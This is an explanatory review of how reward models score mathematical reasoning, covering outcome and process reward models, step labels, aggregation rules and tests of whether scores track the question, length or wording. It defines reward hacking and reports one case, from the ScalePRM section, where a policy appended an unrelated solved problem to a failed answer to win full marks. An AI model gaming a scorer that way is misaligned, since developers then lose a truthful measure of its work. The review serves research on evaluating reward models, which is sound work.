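# What reward models respond to when they score long reasoning

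## What is a reward model, and how can one tell what it responds to?

A reward model is a trained model that takes a question and a response and returns a score. The score stands in for a judgement of the response's quality, so a computer can rank or reward thousands of responses without anyone reading them. Developers use some reward models to steer chatbots toward answers that people like. They use others to score reasoning, mostly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

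Current language models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer it, and this writing is called the reasoning trace. The model that writes it is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) define the action as the next token (a word or part of a word) and the state as the question plus everything written so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected total reward.

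That reward need not come from a trained model. When the answer to a problem is known, a short program can check the policy's final answer against it. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, describes the trade-off between them. An answer check is reliable but doesn't show which steps were useful. A learned scorer gives some indication of this, but it can be biased, badly calibrated or open to reward hacking, where the score rises without the policy achieving what the designers wanted to measure. It therefore matters what raises a learned score, which might go up because the logic holds or because the solution is long and neatly laid out.

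### Scores for solutions and scores for steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from a language model, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time they sampled 100 solutions again and returned the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the language model thirty times larger. They also noticed that a small scorer worked well on the output of a much larger model, and suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

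A reward model is usually trained to output a number r between 0 and 1, with a loss of −log r for a solution marked right and −log(1 − r) for one marked wrong. This loss does not measure whether the reasoning is valid. A solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument counts as right, and the model can lower its loss by using any feature that accompanies right answers in the training set, even if that feature is unrelated to logic.

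A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. The score for step i depends on the question and all the steps up to and including i, so in principle a late score can reflect an early mistake. Model builders mostly define steps by layout, cutting the text at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their policy to put each step on its own line. Their PRM was much better than their ORM at picking correct solutions to competition problems from a large sample, and that result made PRMs popular.

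Most ORMs and PRMs are discriminative. Their builders take a pretrained language model and replace its next-token predictor with a small head that outputs a number. A generative verifier can still write text, and it writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to write a critique of a solution and then say whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of the token "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques.

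In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix for $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The solution being scored treats $10 as the price of the pair, so it charges him $8 for them and calculates a saving of $42 instead of $34. A discriminative model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the pair should cost $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. This example was hand-picked, so it is little evidence of how often the extra writing helps.

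Whether a reward model writes a rationale before its verdict is a separate choice from whether it scores whole solutions or individual steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative models in several formats, including a bare yes or no on the whole solution, a verdict on every step, and a written rationale before every verdict.

### Where the step labels come from

An ORM can be trained on final answers alone, but a PRM normally needs a label for each step. There are three common ways to get these labels.

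Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. Even these labels reflect some personal judgment and contain some error, because labellers could mark a step negative for being unreasonable as well as for being false, and they could pass the entry test by matching the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time.

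In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with sampling. To label the third step of a solution, for example, they gave a language model the question and the first three steps, had it finish the solution eight times, and counted how many attempts reached the known answer. This count gives a Monte Carlo label, which can be hard or soft. The hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, while the soft label is the fraction that succeed. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The method requires only problems with known answers, and Wang and colleagues used it to label about 440,000 solutions. It estimates the chance of success from that step onward, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

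The remaining option is to use another language model as the judge. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters to check every step of 860,000 solutions that also had Monte Carlo labels. They kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. The two methods often disagreed about where the error was, and a PRM will learn from whichever labels its builders train it on. When two PRMs respond to different things, it makes sense to check first whether their labels differ.

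Some recent methods don't use step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generative verifier that writes an analysis, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. The method assumes that a model can't reliably get this verdict right without keeping track of the steps, and the step verdicts are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

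### What people do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a question, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems this way, with N at 1,860. Only the order of the scores among solutions to the same question matters, so a reward model that scored every solution far too low could still be excellent at Best-of-N.

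Guided search uses the score earlier, while the solution is still being written. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, the reward model scores each unfinished solution, and the search continues from the better ones. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes the common variants, such as beam search, which keeps several unfinished solutions going at once, and a block-by-block form of Best-of-N. These methods need scores that are informative partway through a solution.

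In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy itself. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Mistral-7B, a small open model, after every step, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when it received a single ORM score at the end of each solution. A reward model's errors matter much more in training than in picking from a fixed batch, because the policy can drift over many updates toward whatever raises the score. The effects can also outlast one training run. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which policies improved by PRM scores generate the data for training the next PRM.

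### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step, but Best-of-N needs one score per solution. The aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into one, can change which solution is chosen. Suppose two solutions to the same problem have four steps each. The steps of solution A score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, while every step of solution B scores 0.80.

| Aggregation rule | Solution A | Solution B | Solution kept |
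|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.41 | B |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.80 | B |

If each step score is the probability that the step is right given that the earlier ones are, then the product of the scores is the probability that every step is right. Using the minimum score instead treats a solution as no better than its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, solving 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, the product slightly penalises solutions with more steps.

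The last-step rule makes sense for a PRM with Monte Carlo labels, even though it doesn't use the 0.40 directly. Each score from such a PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, and the last estimate is based on the whole solution. On this reading, solution A looked doubtful at its third step and then recovered. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last-step rule worked better for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs with labels from people or from a judge.

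In practice, papers combine step scores in different ways. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, although their labels were Monte Carlo labels. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for the open Skywork PRMs and the minimum for the open Qwen PRMs. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the last step's score, and *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its analysis on the mean. Two papers that test the same PRM may therefore report different quantities.

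The rule for combining step scores can also hide the model's response to a change. Suppose a change of wording raises the score of the second step of solution A from 0.90 to 0.99 and leaves the other step scores alone. The product rises by 10%, but the minimum and the last-step score stay the same, so a researcher who used either of those would report that wording has no effect.

### What it means to attend to something

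Asking what a reward model "attends to" can be confusing, because nearly all reward models are transformers, which have a mechanism called attention. For each token, each layer computes a set of weights over the earlier tokens and uses them to mix in information from those positions. The weights are easy to plot over the text, and the plot seems to show which parts mattered.

Attention weights don't reliably show what a reward model responds to. A large weight shows that information flowed from one position to another, but later layers may discard that information. If the last step puts almost no weight on the question, the question may still have affected the score, because earlier layers may have already copied its numbers into the tokens of the solution.

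A reward model attends to a feature, in the useful sense, if changing only that feature would change the score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as an average treatment effect, a term also used in medical trials. The effect is the score of a response with the feature minus the score of the same response without it, averaged over many responses. *RATE* developed its method for reward models that predict human preferences, but the definition applies unchanged to ORMs and PRMs.

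Dependence in this sense is causal, and the available methods vary in how well they establish it. Most of the controlled studies are also limited to open reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and to short mathematical solutions. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained with a maximum length of 512 tokens. A current reasoning model's trace can run to many thousands of tokens and include abandoned attempts, so a result about short solutions is at best a first guess about long traces.

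### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

The simplest method is to collect scored solutions and see which features correlate with high scores. Suppose a reward model ignores length and gives 0.8 to every correct solution and 0.1 to every wrong one. Suppose also that the policy makes more mistakes when it skips steps, so 80 of its 100 long solutions are correct but only 40 of its 100 short ones are. The long solutions then average 0.66 and the short ones 0.38. Length correlates with score, even though adding words to a solution would not raise its score.

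It is just as easy to miss a real bias. Suppose the same model now adds 0.14 to the score of any long solution, and the long solutions are attempts at harder problems, so 40% of them are correct, compared with 60% of the short ones. Both groups then average 0.52, so the correlation between length and score is zero even though the model rewards length.

A partial remedy is to compare long and short solutions within the correct group and within the wrong group. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in PRMs, uses a causal graph in which correctness and length both affect the score, and tries to separate their effects. But long solutions may also be neater or contain more equations, and researchers can control for such differences only if they have thought of them and measured them.

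Reber and colleagues showed the problem on real text. They took a classifier that rates the sentiment of film reviews, whose scores should not depend on length, and drew samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Although the classifier stayed the same, the apparent effect of length, measured by comparing average scores for long and short reviews, grew with the correlation in the sample. For leading preference reward models, this simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than their causal estimate did. Correlations are therefore useful mainly for suggesting what to test.

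### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation test changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed and records the change in score. Tiwari and colleagues state that a good reward model's score should stay the same when a solution is reworded or padded with redundant phrases, since the logic is unchanged, but should fall sharply when a false assumption is inserted, since that breaks the logic. A fair test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that gave every solution 0.7 would pass the rewording test, and one that marked down any text with signs of editing would do well on the false-assumption test.

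It is hard to change one feature of a text and hold the rest fixed, because researchers usually have a language model make the edits, and language models tend to fix other things too. In one experiment, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors, but the change could be mistaken for evidence that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. To avoid this mistake, the researchers rewrite the text a second time, restoring the opening vowel, and compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the effect of the vowel was zero. This method works if the language model makes the same sort of unwanted change in both rewrites and if those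 changes add to the score independently of the feature being tested.

Another safeguard is to have people inspect the edits. Shihab and colleagues changed solutions in three ways meant to preserve correctness: adding redundant steps, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly". Three annotators checked 500 of the edited solutions. The reasoning remained valid in 96.4% of those with added steps and 98.9% of those with confident phrases, but in only 88.7% of the reordered ones. A lower score would be justified for the other 11.3%. The researchers removed the invalid cases the annotators found, but the full test set has 4,687 solutions, so it probably still contains some invalid reorderings. They also ran controls with neutral filler and random reordering, which help distinguish a response to a particular feature from a general response to odd text.

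Shihab and colleagues distinguish two things to measure, score inflation and correlation collapse. Score inflation is a rise in the score after an edit that should not affect it. Correlation collapse is a weakening of the correlation between score and correctness across the whole test set. An edit that adds 0.1 to every score causes inflation but leaves the correlation unchanged, and Best-of-N would make the same choice as before if every candidate had the edit. If an edit instead moves scores up and down at random, the correlation weakens while the average stays the same. When this random movement is unrelated to both the original score and correctness, the correlation is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + η²), where σ² is the variance of the original scores and η² is the variance of the movement. One of their PRMs had a correlation of 0.381 with correctness before any edits, and random movement with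 the same variance as its scores would reduce that to 0.27.

Their inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. A solution that goes from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, though no one would accept it at either score. If scores cannot exceed 1, a solution that starts above 0.91 can never count. The rate therefore depends on a model's starting scores, so comparisons between models are rough.

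A good perturbation test establishes that the score depends on a feature for solutions like those in the test. It doesn't cover features that nobody thought to change, and a policy may well find some of those during training.

### Taking parts away

Input ablation is a blunter edit, in which one deletes part of the input and scores what remains. Xu and colleagues remove the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer, and record how much the score changes. If removing a part hardly changes the score, the model evidently did not need that part in that test.

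If deleting part of the input barely changes the score, the model may still use that part when it is there. A solution often repeats the question's numbers and goal, so deleting the question may remove little information. A large change is also ambiguous. Few reward models were trained on solutions with the first half missing, so the score may change because the input is unusual.

The size of the change in scores is also a poor guide to which solution ranks first. Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and after an ablation they score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores have fallen by almost half, but the order is the same, so Best-of-N returns the same solution. Suppose four others score 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 before the ablation and 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 after it. The average absolute change is only 0.01, but the solution that ranked first is now third.

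Xu and colleagues therefore also compute Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the solutions before and after the ablation. It is 1 when the order is unchanged, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when the order is reversed. In the invented cases, it is 1 for the first set of four solutions and 0.2 for the second. Rank correlation is useful for studying which solutions a reward model would select, but swapping two equally correct solutions lowers it as much as promoting a wrong solution over a right one.

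Running Best-of-N again with the ablated input avoids this, since one can count how many problems are still solved correctly. But the count reveals little when the reward model adds little accuracy to begin with. In one of Xu and colleagues' set-ups, the policy solved 95.7% of GSM8K problems by itself, and Best-of-16 with the intact input raised this to 96.9%. An ablation that removed the reward model's whole contribution would lower accuracy by about one point. With a weaker policy, an ORM and Best-of-8, average accuracy over four problem sets rose from 24.8% to 35.2%, so the same ablation would lower it by about ten points. A small loss of accuracy is therefore much less informative in the first setting than in the second.

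### Looking inside the model

All these methods use only the text that goes into the reward model and the score that comes out. Probing examines the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A researcher runs many solutions through the model, records the activations at the end of each step, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as whether the step is correct. If the probe does well on solutions it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple classifier can read.

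A reward model can encode information that its score doesn't use. Suppose the model's head computes the score as a weighted sum of the final activations, and some direction in activation space tracks the length of the solution perfectly. A probe would easily find the length information. But if the head's weight vector has no component along that direction, moving the activations along it doesn't change the score, so the head doesn't use the length information encoded there.

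A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If most of the wrong steps in a dataset come from hard problems, a probe for correctness may instead be detecting how hard the problem is, the same confusion as in the length example. Testing the probe on wrong steps in easy problems and right steps in hard ones helps guard against this.

To learn whether the direction a probe found affects the score, a researcher has to shift the activations along that direction, run the remaining layers, and check whether the score changes. This is a perturbation test that edits the activations instead of the text. Changing only one thing at a time is even harder here than with text, because nobody can read an activation to see what else the edit changed.

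## Does the score depend on the question being answered?

When Xu and colleagues deleted the question, the scores changed less than under their other edits, and Best-of-N still picked nearly as many correct solutions, even though a solution is right or wrong only as an answer to some question. They concluded that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, and don't work out whether it solves the problem. But the small effect of deleting the question is weak evidence for this, and their tests with a swapped question show that the question does affect the score.

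### Deleting the question and swapping it

The study covers four open reward models: two Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Small Qwen and Llama policies generated the solutions for five problem sets, which range from grade-school problems in GSM8K to olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to every question to measure changes in score.

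Besides deleting the question or some of the steps, the experiments included two edits that changed the question but not the solution. Question shuffling paired the solution with a question from a different problem. The other edit replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

Deleting the question generally changed the smaller Skywork PRM's scores least. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed them more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them most. Among the edits to the question, shuffling it had a moderate effect and changing its numbers had the largest, most clearly on GSM8K.

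Deleting the question also changed the ranking of solutions less than the other edits did. The rank correlation with the original order rose as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 32, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater consistency in larger sets. But much of the rise may come from how the statistic varies with sample size. If the scores before and after the edit follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.78 in samples of 4 and 0.88 in samples of 32, with no change in the reward model.

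The Best-of-N results matter more in practice. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, and the Llama reward models chose among 8 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model read | Skywork PRM 1.5B | Skywork PRM 7B | Llama ORM 8B | Llama PRM 8B |
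|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution under another question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(For the 7B Skywork PRM, the paper prints 64.5 for the missing last half and 64.7 for the swapped question. Those averages don't match the four scores they summarise, so the table has recalculated ones.)

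When the smaller Skywork PRM selects the solution, accuracy is 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, so the PRM keeps about four fifths of its two-point gain over no selection. But that gain is small, and the paper gives no error bars. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.0% without the question, but that is a difference of only three problems and is probably noise.

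The Llama reward models add far more accuracy, so their results are easier to interpret. Without the question, the ORM loses 3 of the 10 points of accuracy it had added. It loses the same amount when the first half of the solution is missing, and slightly less when the last half is missing. For this model, the question matters about as much as half the solution. Xu and colleagues call the drop minor, which seems to understate it in favor of their thesis.

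When the question was swapped for a wrong one, both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same choices with either question, so these two don't ignore it. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all candidates for a problem were scored against the same wrong question. If each was scored against a different one, some of the drop in performance could come from chance differences in how badly each question fitted its candidate.

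They also write that shuffling does the most damage to both Skywork PRMs. That holds for the 7B model at N = 16, but removing the last half of the solution hurt the 1.5B model more.

### Why deleting the question may delete very little

Tiwari and colleagues use the example of a problem about Jeff, who walks to work and back 5 times a week. His work is 3 miles away, and the question is how many miles he walks. The solution begins by saying that Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, or 6 miles per day. Someone who read only the full solution could reconstruct the question almost perfectly.

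A perfect checker would be in the same position. Let s be the solution and q the question. Without the question, the best possible estimate of the chance that s is correct is

P(correct | s) = Σ P(q | s) · P(correct | q, s),

where the sum runs over all the questions that s might be answering. If the solution repeats enough of the question that only one candidate is plausible, the sum has one term and the estimate equals P(correct | q, s), the score with the question present. A checker that understood every word of the problem would then give the same score either way.

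The question is needed to detect solutions based on a misreading of it. Suppose a solution leaves out Jeff's return journey and answers 3 × 5 = 15. Without the question, this looks like a correct answer to an easier problem. So how much deleting the question hurts performance should depend on how often the policy makes this kind of mistake. This may be partly why the Llama reward models lost more, since they were choosing among solutions from a much weaker policy. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the reward models and the number of candidates also differed.

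Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, provide some indirect evidence that a response contains information about its prompt. They trained a linear decoder to predict a language model's internal representation of a prompt from features of the response alone. On 300 test cases from mathematics, general helpfulness and safety, the decoder's prediction was closer to the true prompt for the original response than for a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases. The decoder did no better than chance when comparing responses people preferred with ones they rejected, so a rejected response apparently identifies its prompt about as well as a preferred one. The study did not measure how much of a maths problem can be recovered from its solution, which would be more useful to know here.

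*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) removes parts of the input to a model that writes mathematical conjectures. It allows for overlap between those parts and draws no causal conclusions from its ablations. Overlap is probably a bigger problem in long reasoning traces, because a trace of many thousands of tokens can restate the question several times, so deleting the original would remove even less information. Nobody has shown this for the reward models discussed here, which were tested on short solutions.

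### When the solution no longer fits

Swapping the question or changing its numbers is a better test, because it makes the solution wrong. If Jeff's work is 8 miles away and he walks there and back 7 times a week, the answer is 112 miles, and a solution that reaches 30 deserves a low score. Even a checker with perfect comprehension would therefore react strongly to the altered numbers, yet Xu and colleagues treat the strong reaction as a sign that the model relies on consistency instead of comprehension.

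Tiwari and colleagues ran similar tests on two PRMs with 7 billion parameters, one from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family. They started from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, and had GPT-4o make the edits. Besides altering the question, they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. Their summary statistics give these average changes in score, with standard deviations in brackets:

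| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question from another problem | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Altered numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question deleted | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Altered numbers lower both models' scores more than an unrelated question does. This is odd if the models work out what the question requires, since a solution about Jeff's walk is at least as wrong an answer to a question about the length of a rope. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so for the Qwen PRM's scores to fall by an average of 0.85, the solutions in the altered-numbers test must have started at an average of 0.85 or more. If the solutions in the shuffling test started about as high, they still averaged at least 0.53 when paired with an unrelated question. Xu and colleagues also found that new numbers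 moved the smaller Skywork PRM's scores more than a new question did.

This is probably because these models respond to local contradictions. When the question gives the distance as 8 miles and the first step uses 3, that step conflicts with a specific number. Under the rope question, no step contradicts anything in particular, and the arithmetic is correct. The training data may encourage this. Policies do miscopy numbers, so a PRM learns to score that mistake lower, but they very rarely answer a completely different problem.

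The false assumptions are harder to interpret. In the published example, a solution that computes a remainder on division by 20 is altered by adding a sentence that assumes a and b are both greater than 20. The rest of the solution is unchanged. The assumption is unjustified but may not affect the answer. The Skywork PRM's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so a fall of only 0.15 could be reasonable. The Qwen PRM was trained to locate the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues use its lowest step score, so one bad sentence is enough to lower the score. Given these training objectives, one would expect a gap between the two models even if both read the solution equally well.

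Tiwari and colleagues also include deleting the question among the edits that a good PRM should penalize heavily. But a good PRM shouldn't penalize the deletion heavily if the solution repeats the question. The Skywork PRM's average fall of 0.20 also needn't harm selection, because a similar fall for every candidate doesn't change their ranking. Best-of-16 selection with the Skywork PRM of the same size solved 67.4% of problems with the question and 67.2% without it, which is consistent with this explanation.

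They are inconsistent about which model misses which fault. In the main text, they write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises mismatched questions, with score changes clustering around −0.8, and that the Qwen PRM largely misses them. In the summary statistics, the Qwen PRM's score falls more on average. The Skywork PRM's mean change there is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more, and the two accounts of this model can't both be right. In one figure caption, they also write that the Qwen PRM misses false assumptions, although its score falls by an average of 0.78 for them.

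The discrepancy affects their advice to combine PRMs with complementary strengths, which assumes that each model catches what the other misses. If the summary statistics are right, the Qwen PRM reacts more strongly than the Skywork PRM to all three edits that introduce an error, so the Skywork PRM would add little. The text and the statistics agree that the Qwen PRM reacts sharply to altered numbers and that the Skywork PRM reacts weakly to false assumptions.

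The data cleaning may also have introduced bias. An automatic check confirmed that each intended fault was present, and people then reviewed the cases where the score had changed by more than 0.5. A harmless "false assumption" that barely changed the score would not have been reviewed, and would count as a failure of the PRM.

In an earlier version of the study, Tiwari and colleagues reported that a substantial fraction of the corrupted solutions kept an unchanged or high score, which seems right on any reading of the numbers. In a later lay summary, they claim that current PRMs act more like fluency detectors than reasoning checkers, which they also base on rewording tests and a training experiment. But the altered-numbers test counts against the strong form of this claim. The edit leaves the solution's text unchanged, so its fluency is the same, yet the Qwen PRM's score falls by 0.85.

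### Newer reward models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of edits on newer mathematical PRMs. The closest replications use reward models that predict which chat response people prefer, so their results are only weak evidence about mathematical PRMs.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used an 8-billion-parameter preference model to score pairs of responses from its training data under randomly chosen prompts. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on its original value. They attribute this to the training loss, which falls whenever the gap in a pair widens. Most pairs occur with only one prompt, so the model can widen the gap using the responses alone.

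Mathematical reward models could use the same shortcut, because their training data rarely pairs a good solution with the wrong question. Yet the Llama reward models lost their ability to select solutions after shuffling, while the preference model's gaps remained. This is possibly because chat responses differ in tone, detail and general quality, which are visible under any prompt, whereas two solutions to the same maths problem may differ only in whether they are right.

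The most recent evidence comes from *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), which tested eighteen open reward models and judges with up to about 72 billion parameters, along with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges. One test replaced every prompt with the same short instruction, such as "Please respond," then averaged the scores of the responses to each original prompt and compared these averages with human ratings. The correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The models therefore needed the prompt to judge which groups of responses were good.

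However, responses to the same original prompt still received similar scores when the prompt was removed. For the two Claude judges, the share of score variation between prompts changed by less than 0.06. So the scores still reflected something that responses to the same prompt had in common, perhaps their topic or typical length, although it wasn't what the human raters valued.

A reward model could also use the question only to estimate how hard the problem is, and lower every candidate's score by the same amount when the problem is hard. Its scores would then depend on the question, but Best-of-N would pick the same candidates as if the model scored them without the question. A test therefore has to check that changing the question changes the ranking of the candidates as well as their scores, and that candidates that better answer the new question move up.

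*RMGAP* (2026) tests this for chat. It takes four responses in different styles and pairs each with a prompt written to suit it, so the best response depends on which prompt the reward model reads. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual one with a prompt about a community workshop for teenagers. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time and could be right in no more than half of the comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer preference model, scores 70.0% overall and 65.9% on reasoning prompts, so it evidently uses the prompt but still makes many mistakes. However, the benchmark measures whether a response suits the style of a request, not whether a proof answers the question.

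In mathematics, *ScalePRM* describes a policy that learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its failed solution. A generative PRM with 14 billion parameters then assessed the added problem and gave full marks. Writing out an assessment had not kept the PRM on the original question. The researchers blocked the trick with format rules, including a ban on any text after the answer, which didn't require the PRM to get better at noticing the switch.

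### A test that would separate consistency from understanding

The evidence rules out the simplest version of the claim by Xu and colleagues, that reward models score the solution without using the question. The scores may depend on what the question asks, or only on whether its numbers and wording conflict with the solution. Either would produce a small change in score when the question is removed and a large one when its numbers are changed. The smaller change with an unrelated question fits the second explanation better, and that is probably the best reading of the mathematical PRMs so far, but the evidence for it is indirect.

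A better experiment would use pairs of questions with the same words and numbers but different meanings. Take these two:

- Question A: Mia has 12 marbles. Tom has 4 more than Mia. How many does Tom have?
- Question B: Mia has 12 marbles. Mia has 4 more than Tom. How many does Tom have?

Solution a is "12 + 4 = 16, so Tom has 16 marbles." Solution b is "12 − 4 = 8, so Tom has 8 marbles." Both are coherent, use only numbers from the question and contain correct arithmetic, so whether each is right depends only on which question it answers.

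Now score all four combinations and compute

D = r(A, a) + r(B, b) − r(A, b) − r(B, a).

A perfect checker gives 1 to each correct match and 0 to each mismatch, so D is 2. If the score is the sum of one term for the question and another for the solution, D is 0, whatever those terms are. This includes a model that gives hard questions lower scores, and one that gives higher scores to tidy solutions or to addition when the question contains the word "more". Counting the words and numbers that the question and solution share also gives 0, because both questions contain the same ones.

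Real tests would need longer problems, and the method in Chi and Wang's *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) could produce solutions to them. It starts with a verified chain of symbolic reasoning, inserts an error at a chosen step, and recomputes every later step as if the error were true. A check confirms that the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Each solution therefore has one known error, and the later steps are consistent with it. Chi and Wang use these solutions mainly to train PRMs, and report better Best-of-8 selection on logical reasoning, with preliminary signs of transfer to mathematics. The same method would produce test cases for D if the inserted error were a misreading of the question.

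A high D would show that the score depends on what the question means. It wouldn't prove that the model had followed the reasoning, since the model could solve the problem itself and compare answers.

The same pairs could also show how far solutions that repeat the question explain the small effect Xu and colleagues found from deleting it. Without a question, a perfect checker that treated A and B as equally likely would give both marble solutions 0.5. If solution a instead began "Tom has 4 more than Mia", the same checker should score it close to 1 even without the question. The test would compare how far real scores fall in these two versions when the question is deleted.

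## Do length, wording and format raise the score?

Two studies of PRMs found different effects of length. *CoLD* reports that steps score higher when a language model rewrites them to be longer without changing their meaning. When Tiwari and colleagues made solutions wordier, average scores fell slightly, by 0.01 for the Qwen PRM and 0.03 for the Skywork PRM.

The suspicion that reward models score long text higher predates both studies. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a preference model's scores for 4,000 chat responses and found that they rose strongly with length. This correlation doesn't show that length itself raised the scores, because longer chat responses may well be more helpful. In reasoning, however, wording the same correct step at greater length shouldn't make it more correct.

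### Two ways of adding words

*CoLD* took solutions to problems from MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a harder relative of GSM8K, and lengthened every step, either by repeating its text or by having DeepSeek rewrite it a little more fully, with instructions to keep any mistakes. In 95.3% of 300 pairs checked by hand, the longer version kept the original meaning. The same PRM then scored both versions. In a plot of each step's score against its length, the rewritten steps score higher than the originals.

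*CoLD* doesn't name the PRM behind the plot or give the average rise in score. The plot covers only the rewritten steps, not the repeated ones. The repeated steps would be a cleaner test, because a rewrite can add explanation. In the published example, the rewrite states that the position of a point corresponds to an angle in the polar coordinate system, which the original step leaves implicit. A slightly higher score for the fuller version might be fair.

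The rewrites that changed the meaning matter less. If they make up 4.7% of the pairs, they could raise the average by at most 0.047, and only if every one of them raised a step's score from 0 to 1.

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured the score of the whole solution. These are the average changes, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
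|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |

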